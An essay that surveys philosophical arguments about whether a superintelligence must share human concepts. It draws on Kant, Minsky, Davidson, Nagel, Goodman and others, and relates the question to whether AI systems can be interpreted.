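# Must an artificial superintelligence think in human-like concepts?

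## What it means for a mind to share our concepts

People understand the world by sorting it into kinds, such as dogs, debts, electrons and birthdays. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether every sufficiently intelligent mind would have to sort it in much the same way, or whether an artificial superintelligence could understand and act on the world through concepts that humans lack. Researchers who hope to check an AI system by reading its internal workings will find this much harder if the system reasons in terms nobody recognises. The undated essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* discusses this worry throughout. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work.)

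A person watching a shopper walk towards a supermarket till with a full basket uses ideas of money, prices and theft to predict that the shopper will stop and pay. Another mind might predict the same movements without any of those ideas, by calculating where every particle in the shop will go next. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) discusses a larger-scale version of this case, which he credits to Robert Nozick. Martian super-physicists observe Wall Street as particles, with no notion of brokers or bids, yet they can predict days ahead which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average.

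Both minds predict correctly, but they group things differently. For the person, handing over coins, tapping a card and holding up a phone are three ways of paying. For the physicist, they are three unrelated trajectories. Dennett thinks a Martian would miss a real pattern in the world, however good its predictions, if it never noticed that many different finger movements would have placed the same order for shares. Even if he is wrong about that, a mind could make every prediction people make without sharing their concepts.

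### Concepts, representations and ontologies

A concept is a reusable way of grouping things, which a mind draws on to recognise, predict and infer. Its extension is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "dog" is all dogs. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main answers: a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language; an ability, such as telling cats from non-cats and drawing inferences about cats; or an abstract object, the meaning that a word expresses.

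Whether concepts are abstract objects or mental representations matters less for comparing minds than it may seem, because both views can allow for concepts that no human has. Christopher Peacocke, who takes concepts to be abstract objects, points out that humans may never acquire some concepts, because of their intellectual limitations or because the expanding sun kills them first. He doubts that the mental-representation view can allow for this. Its defenders reply that an unacquired concept is a type of representation that has no instance in anyone's head yet.

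In an AI system, a representation is the internal state that encodes an input. In a neural network, this is usually a list of numbers. Many representations are not concepts. In *Concepts*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2024) gives an example from hearing. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l", so something in their heads sorts the two. But a listener can do this without being able to think about the sound "r", because the sorting happens in one part of the mind and the rest of the mind cannot use it.

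Dennett describes a thermostat with an internal state that goes with the room being too cold. The same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank, so it is a stretch to say that it has a concept of heat. Dennett then imagines gradually improving the device. It gets an eye that can spot shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg is probably cold in December, and the job of choosing and buying its own fuel. With each addition, more things can cause the internal state, and the device can draw more conclusions from it. By the end, it is hard to imagine any other job the device could do, and Dennett is happy to say that it has beliefs about heat. There is no sharp line between the first device and the last, which is a reason for caution about claims that a network "has the concept" of something because its activations differ between two sets of pictures.

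A person can reuse the same concept for very different purposes. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives the example of the sun, a concept a person can use when watching it rise, missing its warmth in winter or describing somebody cheerful. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) uses the example of addition, which a person can apply whenever there are two numbers to add. Many theorists also require that concepts recombine freely, so that someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce must also be able to think that Bryce loves Anji. Shea's own definition goes further and ties concepts to deliberate conscious thought, though he allows that they may also occur in non-conscious processing.

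When the other mind is a machine, the definition of "concept" should not require consciousness. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and deliberately left open whether it would be conscious. If having concepts required consciousness, the question of whether a superintelligence shares ours would become a question about whether it feels anything rather than how it sorts the world.

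An ontology is the set of kinds of things a mind uses to model the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an artificial agent whose ontology comes from classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a fixed temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If quantum mechanics replaces its classical physics, the new ontology may contain no atoms, and it becomes unclear what the goal refers to. A mind can also have several ontologies at once, like a physicist who thinks in terms of quantum fields at work and tables and chairs at home.

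### Three grades of likeness

Suppose a people have lived for generations in a hot lowland and have never seen snow. They have no word for it and no thoughts about it. If some of them went up a mountain in winter, they would immediately recognise snow as a distinct kind of stuff, without needing thousands of examples.

The strongest grade of likeness is having the same concepts, which means that the other mind sorts cases as other people do. The lowlanders meet this standard only once they are on the mountain, where they soon learn to tell snow from frost and wet sand about as well as anyone. The middle grade is having translatable concepts, which means that at least one side can express the other's concepts through its own. The lowlanders meet this standard while still in the valley, because they can understand a traveller who describes water so cold that it falls from the sky in soft white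 flakes and turns back to water in the hand. The weakest grade is a shared framework, which requires only basic categories such as object, cause and number. The lowlanders already have these, but a creature without them might be unable to pick out anything in the same snowfield.

The lowlanders lack the concept because of their weather, so how quickly they learn it on the mountain is a better guide to what kind of mind they have. The same goes for comparing a superintelligence's mind with ours. It will have concepts that people lack, if only because it has met things they have not. It is harder to know whether people would learn those concepts as quickly as the lowlanders do if someone showed them what the superintelligence had seen.

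*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) treats possession of a concept as a matter of degree, measured in bits as T(c) − R(c), where T(c) is the information it takes to represent the concept c in full and R(c) is the information a particular mind still needs to represent it. In one worked example, a word-processing program still needs 36,316 bits to represent a text, so it already possesses 550,684 bits, or 94%. The lowlanders, who already have the concepts of water, cold and white, would presumably need very little more for snow. The degree of possession can also be negative. Human intuitions about space may interfere with learning relativity so much that a person needs more information to acquire the concept than it takes to specify it. The paper's term for this is "anti-possession". Some of a superintelligence's concepts could be like this for people, translatable in principle but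 very hard to learn.

Translation can also lose information. De Blanc gives an agent a model of a corridor with four positions and the goal of standing at the right-hand end, but the agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc searches by computer for the pair of mappings, one in each direction, that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. The two ends translate cleanly. The middle position of the new corridor has no counterpart in the old one, and the mapping splits it almost evenly between the two old inner positions. Translating it into the old model and back gives the middle position again with a probability of only about 0.28. The goal is preserved because it concerns only the right-hand end, but a goal that depended on the middle position would have been preserved poorly.

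Two minds can share a concept while holding different beliefs about the thing it refers to. A patient who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles is mistaken about arthritis, but Shea, who takes the example from Tyler Burge, explains that patient and doctor can have concepts of the same disease while holding different information about it. He calls such information (typical examples, causes, associations) "conceptions", and it varies from person to person and from one occasion to the next. Two concepts can also differ even though they refer to the same thing. Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star without realising that both were Venus. Minds that agree on familiar cases may still disagree on new ones. An image classifier might separate dogs from everything else in its test photographs by some quirk of fur texture, then fail to classify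 a shaved poodle as a dog. Comparisons between minds are therefore more informative when they include cases that neither mind has met before.

### Having a concept and thinking with it

Dennett noticed a flaw in his Martian story, in which a Martian competes against a human at prediction. The human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her husband tells her he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by tracking everything on the road, including every near-collision. But a Martian who enters a contest with a human is already treating that human as something with beliefs and a wish to win. Martians who observe, theorise and talk to one another must also see themselves that way. So Dennett concludes that they must have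 the concepts of belief and desire, even if they somehow fail to apply them to us.

A milder version of the same split is common among people. An anthropologist can learn a village's concept of a witch well enough to predict whom the neighbours will accuse next, and never use it to explain a failed harvest. A superintelligence could treat money, or most human concepts, the same way. Bostrom counts social skills among the fields in which it excels, so it would be very good at predicting people, and modelling the concepts they use seems an obvious way to do it. That would tell us little about the concepts it uses to design a power grid. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* therefore treats the matter episode by episode. One can find out whether a system's ontology contains the concept of a human being at all, and separately whether, on a given occasion, the system predicted somebody's behaviour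 with the concepts people apply to each other or with some unfamiliar model.

Behaviour can also suggest a concept that is not there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Dennett's examples, a chess program that we can sensibly say thinks it should get its queen out early, even though its programming contains no representation with that content. An observer who saw only its games would have good reason to believe it contained one.

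### How strong a claim, and about which concepts

Someone who says that a superintelligence will share human concepts may mean that nothing could be a mind, or at least a capable one, without them. A single coherent counterexample would refute this, even an imaginary one, which is why philosophers bring up Martians. A more moderate claim is that capable minds usually end up with human-like concepts, because of how the world is built or how efficient learning works. This claim allows for a few exceptions, and testing it requires comparing many different minds. The most modest claim covers only systems trained on human data, such as language models, which might have human concepts simply because human writing is full of them. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that learning a language already means learning the ontology that comes with it. Even if the modest claim held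 for every existing language model, we still wouldn't know what concepts a system would learn from raw sensor readings alone.

People often conflate these claims, and the available evidence makes that easy. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that there are few distinct kinds of mind to examine (humans, some animals and current AI) and no data on generally superhuman systems. Most of the AI systems that people talk to also learned from human text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* notes that researchers still debate whether even these systems have concepts with the key properties of human ones. Strength and grade also vary independently. For example, someone can consistently hold that any mind must have some notion of an object and doubt that many would have the notion of a weekend.

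The answer may also depend on the kind of concept. Perceptual concepts, such as "dog" or "round", apply directly to what people perceive. Theoretical concepts, such as "field" or "gene", describe structure underneath the appearances. Purpose-made concepts, such as the pawn in chess or offside in football, exist because somebody invented an activity that needed them. This division follows *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, which calls purpose-made concepts "specialized". Money, which exists because people collectively treat certain things as money, is closer to a purpose-made concept than to a perceptual one.

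These kinds overlap. Shea cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil in which children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk, even after it has come to look and behave like a cat. So even a child's concept of a skunk contains a little theory that something inside the animal makes it what it is. Another mind could agree with people about which animals look like skunks and still disagree with them about whether this one is a skunk.

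The alignment researcher John Wentworth is among those who expect convergence. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world's structure leads a wide range of minds to the same high-level concepts. AISafety.info stresses that these minds are meant to include aliens and superintelligences. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky instead expects AI to have concepts alien to ours. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects such concepts mainly among theoretical and purpose-made ones, remarking that people have replaced the ancient Greeks' fundamental physics but largely kept their idea of a dog.

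## Philosophical arguments that every mind must share some of our concepts

Nobody can examine every possible mind, so anyone who claims that all minds must share some human concepts needs an argument about what it takes to have a mind. Some philosophers argue from what it takes to experience a world, and others from what it takes to understand what another creature says. A more practical argument starts from the fact that anything that solves problems has limited time and memory. These arguments all concern very general concepts, such as object, cause, number and truth, so even if they succeed, another mind might still lack more specific concepts, such as that of a dog.

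### Kant on objects and causes

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that a mind must supply twelve concepts, which he called the categories, to experience a world rather than a stream of sensations. They include cause and substance (something that persists while its properties change). Kant thought that people do not learn the categories from experience, because without them there would be no experience to learn from.

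Kant's argument starts from self-consciousness. For a series of experiences to belong to one mind, that mind must be able to think of each of them as its own. It can do this only if it connects them according to rules, instead of having one after another. He then claims that connecting experiences in this way means treating them as experiences of objects, which are a certain way regardless of how one perceives them. The categories are the most general of these rules, so a mind without them might have sensations but could not experience a world.

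Kant adds a separate argument for the concept of cause. Someone looking over a house may see the roof before the ground floor, but could have looked in the opposite order. Someone watching a ship drift downstream must see it higher up the river first and lower down afterwards. Perceptions follow one another in both cases, so their sequence alone does not show that the ship moved and the house stood still. Kant concludes that the observer must think of the ship's positions as following one another by a rule, which means thinking of the movement as caused.

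P. F. Strawson, in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), called this last step "a non sequitur of numbing grossness". If the ship was upstream first, an observer with a clear view has to see it there first, but it does not follow that anything had to make the ship go downstream. Kant shows that the order of events determines the order of perceptions, and he treats this as proof that something determines the order of events.

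Kant meant the categories to apply to any mind, human or not, that receives its material from outside and thinks about it with concepts. He contrasted such minds with a divine intellect, which would create its objects by thinking of them and for which the categories would mean nothing. A superintelligence that gets its data from cameras or text receives its material from outside, so by Kant's account the categories would apply to it. He was more cautious about space and time, which he regarded as the human way of perceiving, and said we cannot tell whether other thinking beings perceive in the same way. But in the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), he admitted that he could not explain why our understanding has exactly these categories and no others. Without such an explanation, it is hard to rule out a mind that connects its experiences by different rules.

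Strawson tried to keep what was right in Kant's argument without the theory that the mind imposes structure on the world. On his version, a being that can think of its experiences as its own must be able to distinguish how things seem from how they are. Suppose such a being hears a sound growing fainter. To wonder whether the sound is fading or whether the being has moved away from it, the being needs the idea of something that can go on existing unheard. That requires a concept of objects and enough regularity in the world to recognise them again, but it does not require every event to have a strict cause. If this argument works, it establishes the weakest grade of likeness, a shared framework, and that framework contains less than Kant's.

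A transcendental argument tries to show that something must be so because experience or thought would otherwise be impossible. In *Transcendental Arguments* (1968), Barry Stroud raised what became the standard objection, that such arguments show at most that we must believe there are lasting objects. He argued that proving the objects exist takes a further premise, roughly that a claim has meaning only if we can find out whether it is true. This was a serious problem for Kant, who wanted to refute scepticism. It matters less for comparing minds, because a superintelligence that had to think in terms of lasting objects would share our framework even if there were no lasting objects.

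Stroud's worry still applies in another form. If people cannot make sense of a mind without the concept of an object, that may reflect a limit on human understanding rather than on what minds are possible. The argument also assumes that the mind is self-conscious, which is easy to deny of a machine. A system could predict, plan and design without ever thinking of an experience as its own, and neither Kant's argument nor Strawson's would apply to it.

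### Minsky's argument from limited resources

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reached a similar list of concepts without relying on self-consciousness. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky 1985) argues that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways, though Minsky calls his arguments for this "very weak". Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and has to represent its situation to cope with those limits. Minsky thinks it needs the concept of a thing to manage space and materials, and the concept of a goal to manage time.

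Minsky argues that a mind must recognize objects in order to learn. Suppose a scene has 50 features, each of which may be present or absent. That allows 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, about a quadrillion. A mind that stored each scene as an undivided whole would almost never meet the same one twice, so nothing it had learned would help with the next one. A mind needs instead to pick out groups of features that predictably go together, and these groups are what Minsky means by objects.

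Minsky treats causes in a similar way. For him, one thing causes another if it helps predict which actions will bring the other about. If many small effects combine, the number of combinations grows exponentially and the mind cannot keep track of them. It does better to divide the situation into parts, so that the effects of an action mostly stay within one part. This notion of cause is much weaker than Kant's, because it only has to help the mind predict better than chance.

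Minsky imagines a critic who suggests that aliens might perceive whole scenes as a formless flow, without separate things. He replies that this would be inefficient, because a mind that divides a scene into parts can apply all its machinery to each part in turn. A memory that worked like a hologram could easily detect whether one picture contained another, but it could not easily detect whether a picture contained two parts in a particular relation. Neural networks have since made this contrast less clear, because they often spread information about a single feature across many numbers, yet they learn from scenes that never repeat exactly. But they still have to find combinations of features that recur, as the argument from the 50 features requires.

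The paper's most original argument is about arithmetic. With his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky began working through the simplest possible Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one. Minsky regards this as a fragment of counting. He infers that any mind that develops by trying simple processes first will find counting long before any alternative, because even the simplest alternative is far more complicated. He calls this the sparseness principle.

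Arithmetic is also hard to alter slightly. Suppose somebody wants a number system without 4. If 2 plus 2 makes 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once the inventor has adjusted every other number to match, they have only renamed the old numbers. Treating 139 and 145 as the same number would make 6 equal zero and 4 plus 5 equal 3. Mathematicians use systems like that, but nobody could use one to keep track of real things.

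For numbers, Minsky's argument would establish the strongest grade of likeness, because an alien's arithmetic would be exactly ours. For objects, causes and goals, it would establish only a shared framework, and he only suspects that these are as isolated as arithmetic. The experiment is weak evidence because a few thousand machines are a tiny sample, and which processes count as simple depends partly on the notation used to write the rules. A machine that lengthens a string also seems to have no more concept of number than a thermostat has of heat, so there is a large step from finding such a process to having a reusable concept.

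Minsky's caveats matter even more for a superintelligence. He concedes that we may be unable to communicate with aliens who have evolved so far that their concerns are unintelligible to us. His arguments may apply only to relatively early stages of mental evolution, in which beings still care about survival, communication and expanding their control over the physical world. He hopes that even the more advanced aliens would need to keep track of the space and time they use. A superintelligence would also have finite memory and energy, so it would probably share at least this kind of bookkeeping with us, but that is a very small part of human thought.

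### Physics without individual objects or simple causes

Modern physics is a good test of these arguments because it already describes the world in ways that do not fit everyday ideas of object and cause. Swapping two coins produces a new arrangement even if they look alike, but physicists do not count swapping the two electrons in a helium atom as producing a new state. This makes it hard to treat each electron as an individual with its own history. In quantum field theory, particles are excitations of a field, and a field can be in a state with no definite number of particles.

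Bertrand Russell argued in *On the Notion of Cause* (1912) that advanced sciences had stopped looking for causes. Their equations relate the state of a system at one time to its state at another, and often work equally well forwards and backwards in time. In Newton's theory of gravity, the positions and velocities of the planets today determine where they were last year, just as they determine where they will be next year. Radioactive decay is an even harder case for Kant, because standard quantum mechanics gives only a probability that a particular atom will decay in the next minute, and nothing in the theory determines when it will. Physicists can use this theory without assuming that each decay follows from an earlier event by a strict rule.

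A defender of Kant can point out that physicists find all this out by reading instruments. A detector's readings can be compared only if it remains the same detector over time, so the evidence for a theory without individual objects comes from people who experience a world of objects. This is a reasonable defence of substance as a condition of human experience, but a much weaker argument that a machine would need the concept, since a machine might treat its readings only as a stream of numbers.

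Causes seem harder to do without when choosing what to do. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down won't start one. Nancy Cartwright argued in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) that we need causal laws to tell which actions will work, because facts about which events go together aren't enough. Minsky also defines causes by their usefulness for action, so his version survives Russell's criticism for the same reason. A mind could avoid causes by calculating the full physical consequences of every possible action, as the Martian super-physicists might, but this would take an enormous amount of calculation. Limited resources would push even a very capable system towards something like causes.

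It is less clear how much this would tell us about the system's objects. Any predictable group of features counts as an object in Minsky's sense, so a storm system or a pattern of trading across several markets would qualify as well as a chair. A superintelligence could fully satisfy his argument with objects that no human has ever picked out.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Donald Davidson asks what could justify us in saying that another creature has alien concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argues against the idea that there could be rival conceptual schemes, systems of concepts that organise experience, with no way of translating between them. He ties schemes to languages and counts languages that translate into one another as expressing the same scheme. Whether a mind could have completely alien concepts then depends on whether it could have a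 language that we cannot translate.

Much of this builds on W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), which describes a linguist trying to learn a language from scratch. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", the obvious translation, but it could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", since these are in view whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which local expression means "the same", and a different decision could make a different translation of "gavagai" fit the answers. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. He called this the indeterminacy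 of translation.

Quine's thesis makes it hard to use translation as evidence that others share our concepts. In a passage Davidson quotes, Quine observes that we are bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own when we translate it. If people translated a superintelligence's outputs and found familiar objects in them, they might have introduced those objects in translating. Minsky has a partial answer to such puzzles. Asked how two people can know they mean the same thing by "green", he says that if two meanings are outwardly indistinguishable, one will probably be vastly more complicated, so both people will have learned the simpler one. This argument is convincing for counting but less so for rabbits, because the idea of an undetached rabbit part is not much more complicated than the idea of a rabbit.

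#### Complete failure of translation

Davidson first considers a language with no significant part that we could translate. He notes that one could quickly reject this possibility by saying that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity is not speech. He believes this is true, but he thinks that simply asserting it would make translatability part of the definition of a language, so he looks for an argument for it.

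Davidson begins with the beliefs that speech requires. To assert that perseverance keeps honour bright, a speaker must intend to represent herself as believing exactly that. It seems unlikely that we could attribute such a specific belief to anyone without being able to translate her words. Someone might instead argue that a chain of translations could lead to a language we cannot translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and speakers of Saturnian can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian cannot be translated into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian speaker was translating at all. If she told us she was, we would start to wonder whether we had translated her Saturnian correctly.

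His main argument is that nobody has explained what an untranslatable scheme would be. Some people describe a scheme as organising the world. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. In the same way, a language can organise the world only by sorting things that are already in it. If we can pick out those things too, we have a basis for translation.

People also describe a conceptual scheme as something that fits the evidence of the senses. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". To see whether that makes sense, he uses the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth, which requires the theory to specify when each sentence of a language is true. A theory for German, written in English, would include the statement that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only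 if snow is white, where "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that we cannot understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation into a language we know.

One objection to this last step is that a Martian logician could write a theory of truth for Martian in Martian, and it would pass Tarski's test without anyone translating a word into English. The test requires translation into the language of whoever writes the theory, who need not be human. The test therefore gives us no reason to think that every truth can be translated into a human language, unless we also assume that humans must be able to write the theory.

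#### Partial failure and the principle of charity

Davidson then turns to languages that we can translate only in part. An interpreter with no dictionary does not know what the speakers believe or what their sentences mean, but she can observe which sentences they hold true and when. To get started, she has to assume that the speakers are right about most things, an assumption known as the principle of charity. If they assent to a sentence when it rains and at no other time, she can then infer that the sentence probably means that it is raining. Davidson says that charity is not optional, because an interpreter cannot count anything the speakers say as a mistake until she has matched many of their sentences to sentences of her own.

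Charity allows that others sometimes make mistakes. Davidson's example is a friend who sees a ketch sail past and says "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats differ in the position of the smaller mast.) The friend might have misjudged the boat, but if his eyesight is good and he had a clear view, he more plausibly uses the word "yawl" differently. His companion can weigh the two explanations because he and the friend agree about everything else.

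Sometimes no evidence can settle whether a superintelligence has different beliefs from ours or different concepts. Suppose that it accepts a sentence that we translate as "The same person can be in two places at once." We might say that it has a strange belief about people, or that we have mistranslated its word as "person", because the word covers programs, which can run in many places at once. According to Davidson, no general principle or appeal to evidence can force us to say that such a difference is in the concepts rather than the beliefs. He concludes that even partial failures of translation cannot give a clear meaning to the idea of a different conceptual scheme. The surrounding agreement makes a local failure intelligible, but if failures become too widespread, we lose our reason for attributing beliefs at all.

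If the argument works, it shows that every creature with a language has translatable concepts, the middle grade of likeness. It does not show that we all have the same concepts. Davidson does not say that all speakers share one scheme, because he thinks that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are one. Anyone who cites him as evidence that a superintelligence will converge on our way of seeing the world claims more than he did.

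Charity is also easier to apply to some subjects than to others. Mantykoski (2006) explains in *Untranslatable Languages* that the first utterances we can understand must be about the people and objects around us, because both we and the speaker can observe them. Abstract concepts come later, through description and definition. We would therefore have a good chance of working out a superintelligence's word for "rain", but its theories, where alien concepts are most likely to be, might contain thousands of sentences that no human can check.

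### Nagel's objection and the best reply to it

According to Terence Rajivan Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), Thomas Nagel attacks the claim that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of in the sixth chapter of *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel attributes this claim to Davidson and calls it a form of idealism, the view that the world depends on minds. He argues by analogy. People with a permanent mental age of nine cannot conceive of some things that other people understand. There could be beings whose understanding exceeds ours in the same way, so there could be truths that we will never be able to understand.

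Nagel also imagines a world where everyone has a mental age of nine and a philosopher among them wonders whether there are truths that none of them can understand. There would be such truths, so a colleague who told him that the idea made no sense would be wrong. Our own situation seems no different.

We cannot answer Nagel by saying that we could enhance our brains until we understood these truths. Edward says in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?* that by "us" Nagel seems to mean beings whose mental powers are not greatly above or below his own, so a sufficiently enhanced person would no longer count. Edward rejects the label "idealism", since someone can hold that everything is conceivable by people like us and also believe that mountains would exist if there were no minds. But Nagel's analogy does not depend on the label, so a superintelligence might have thoughts that people cannot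 have even if nobody in the dispute is an idealist.

Colin McGinn developed a similar idea called "cognitive closure". His 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* defines a type of mind as closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp a property that a rat cannot. McGinn (1993) suggests that philosophy's oldest problems may be hard because of the kind of minds we have, though he asks readers only for "mere respect" for the hypothesis. He acknowledges that such a hypothesis can't be demonstrated in the usual way. It is difficult for us to distinguish a problem that our minds can never solve from one that nobody has solved yet.

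Writers often use animals to make the same point. A reviewer of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books compared people who might be unable to grasp a more advanced physics to a dog that cannot understand calculus. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, whose argument Mantykoski discusses, uses cats. If cats have simple thoughts but cannot think about complex numbers, then superintelligent Martians could have thoughts as closed to us as ours are to cats. The Martians might speak our language well and tell us that only their simpler expressions have English equivalents. Mantykoski answers on Davidson's behalf that cats have no language and so, on Davidson's view, no thoughts. Cats therefore differ from people in kind, while Martians and people both use language. This reply is less effective against Nagel's example of people with a mental age of nine, because they use language just as other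 adults do.

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Just before this, he describes a visitor to a country with entirely strange traditions who has mastered the language and still does not understand the people. On one common reading, we might likewise translate every word the lion says and still not see why he says it, because we do not share his way of life. Davidson's argument does not rule this out. We could be able to translate each of a superintelligence's sentences and still not understand what it was doing with them.

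Davidson's best answer to Nagel distinguishes what a language can express from what its speakers can understand. Edward illustrates this with a child who knows how to play chess and watches a player resign when the opponent can force checkmate in four moves. The players demonstrate this on the board, but the child cannot follow, and tests show that the child will never be able to follow positions this complicated. Yet the child has every concept in the explanation, including king, move and checkmate. Similarly, English might be able to express everything a superior being knows, in sentences that no human could ever follow. Davidson could then accept that some truths will always be beyond human understanding and still deny that any truth is untranslatable.

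This separates two things that Nagel did not distinguish. Edward adds that Nagel never addresses Davidson's actual reason, his appeal to Tarski. But Edward's example shows only that a truth can be beyond us even when we have all the concepts it requires. It does not show that we have the required concepts in every such case. Some of the children Nagel has in mind cannot understand mathematical truths because they lack the concepts and cannot acquire them.

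Mantykoski tries to cover this case as well. He separates intelligence, which comes in degrees, from rationality, which every language user has. Many English speakers may be unable to learn what a Hausdorff space is (a concept from the mathematics of shapes and spaces), but "Hausdorff space" is still an English phrase. In the same way, the Martians could coin English words for their own concepts, and humans could learn these words in principle, even if most of the words proved too difficult in practice.

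That reply defends Davidson by weakening his conclusion. The chess explanation uses only words the child already understands, so it expresses the truth through the child's concepts. A new word supplied by a Martian only gives English speakers a sound to repeat, and perhaps some idea of when Martians use it, but the concept behind it is still Martian. If adding such words counts as translation, then every language is translatable almost by definition, and people could have a complete English translation of a superintelligence's plans without being able to understand it.

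Mantykoski also considers Martians whose communication is as far beyond language as language is beyond anything cats do. He says this "superlanguage" would not be a language, so Davidson's argument would not apply to it. Davidson's position survives, but so does the worry about alien minds, as long as we don't call their superlanguage a language. A superintelligence could speak fluent English to people and do most of its thinking in a superlanguage.

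### What would fix the contents of an AI system's thoughts

Whether an AI system has alien concepts depends partly on what makes its internal states about one thing rather than another. Davidson's later answer is based on communication. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) argues that thought needs at least two creatures who respond to the same things in their surroundings and to each other's responses. He calls this three-way relation triangulation. One purpose of triangulation, as *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* explains, is to settle which item in a chain of causes a thought is about. When somebody watches television, the chain includes the set, the light travelling to her eyes and the stimulation of her retinas. A second viewer reacts to the same set but has different retinas, which gives us a reason to say that both are thinking about the set.

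According to Davidson's triangulation theory, a mind can have thoughts only by sharing a world with others. If this is true, it is good news for anyone hoping to understand a superintelligence. But the theory also implies that a system that learned from sensor readings and never communicated with anyone would have no thoughts, even if it could design a working fusion reactor. Many people will regard that as a reason to reject the theory. Davidson says that his case for linking thought to language falls well short of a proof, and that it depends partly on what he thinks we know about creatures like us. A superintelligence might differ from us in the relevant respects.

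Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply theories of this kind to AI directly. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that AI systems can have contents, meaning that their states and outputs can be about things, and that these contents depend largely on how a system is connected to the world outside it. Philosophers developed their accounts of that connection for people, so Cappelen and Dever recommend removing the features that are peculiar to human beings before applying them to machines. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, they define alien content as content that human beings do not or cannot express. They find it highly plausible that sophisticated systems such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, have some. ("Metasemantics" is the study of what gives words and mental states their meanings.)

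The choice of theory can determine whether a concept counts as familiar or alien. Imagine a network that reads chest X-rays and has an internal state that becomes active for most tumours, but also for the marks left by one brand of scanner that is common in cancer hospitals. If a state is about whatever the designers trained the network to detect, this one is about tumours, and the network is sometimes wrong. If a state is about whatever reliably causes it, this one is about a mixture of tumours and scanner marks for which doctors have no word, and the network is usually right. The principle of charity gives an interpreter some reason to prefer the second reading, because it makes more of the network's judgements true, even though it also makes the network's concept stranger.

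People can express some contents they have no word for. "Tumour or scanner mark" is an odd category, but the phrase expresses it, so it is alien only in the sense that nobody had a use for it before. Cappelen and Dever's definition also covers contents that humans could not express at all. An example of these is much harder to give, because stating one would show that humans can express it. Davidson would take this as a sign that the idea of such contents is empty. But Nagel's philosopher with a mental age of nine could not have given an example either, and he was right that some contents were beyond him.

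## Whether the structure of the world fixes which concepts are useful

The arguments about what a mind needs cover only very general concepts, such as object and cause. The obvious defence of a concept like "dog" is that dogs really are alike. They have similar bodies, ancestors and diseases, so a mind that has met a few dogs can predict a lot about the next one by grouping it with them. If much of the world is like this, very different minds could end up with many of the same concepts because those concepts help them predict things. But it is hard to say what makes dogs "really" alike, and two arguments from the last century show that logic and past observations can't settle this on their own.

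### Grue and the ugly duckling

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, such as 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two lead to different predictions about an emerald first examined in 2101.

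Goodman used a second word, "bleen", to show that whether grue looks like an artificial mixture of two colours and a date depends on which words one started with. A thing is bleen if it is blue and examined before 2100, or green and not examined before then. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would need a date to define "green". For them, a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before then.

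Goodman's own solution, which he called entrenchment, was that people are justified in projecting "green" into the future because they have so often done so before. This gives a mind with a different history no reason to prefer green. A better reply is that a grue detector needs more parts than a green detector. A light meter can pick out green things without a clock, but a grue detector would also need the date and a record of whether anyone had examined the stone earlier. Changing the vocabulary does not remove these extra parts. But this reply relies on how light and matter behave, so logic and a list of past observations are not enough on their own to justify preferring green.

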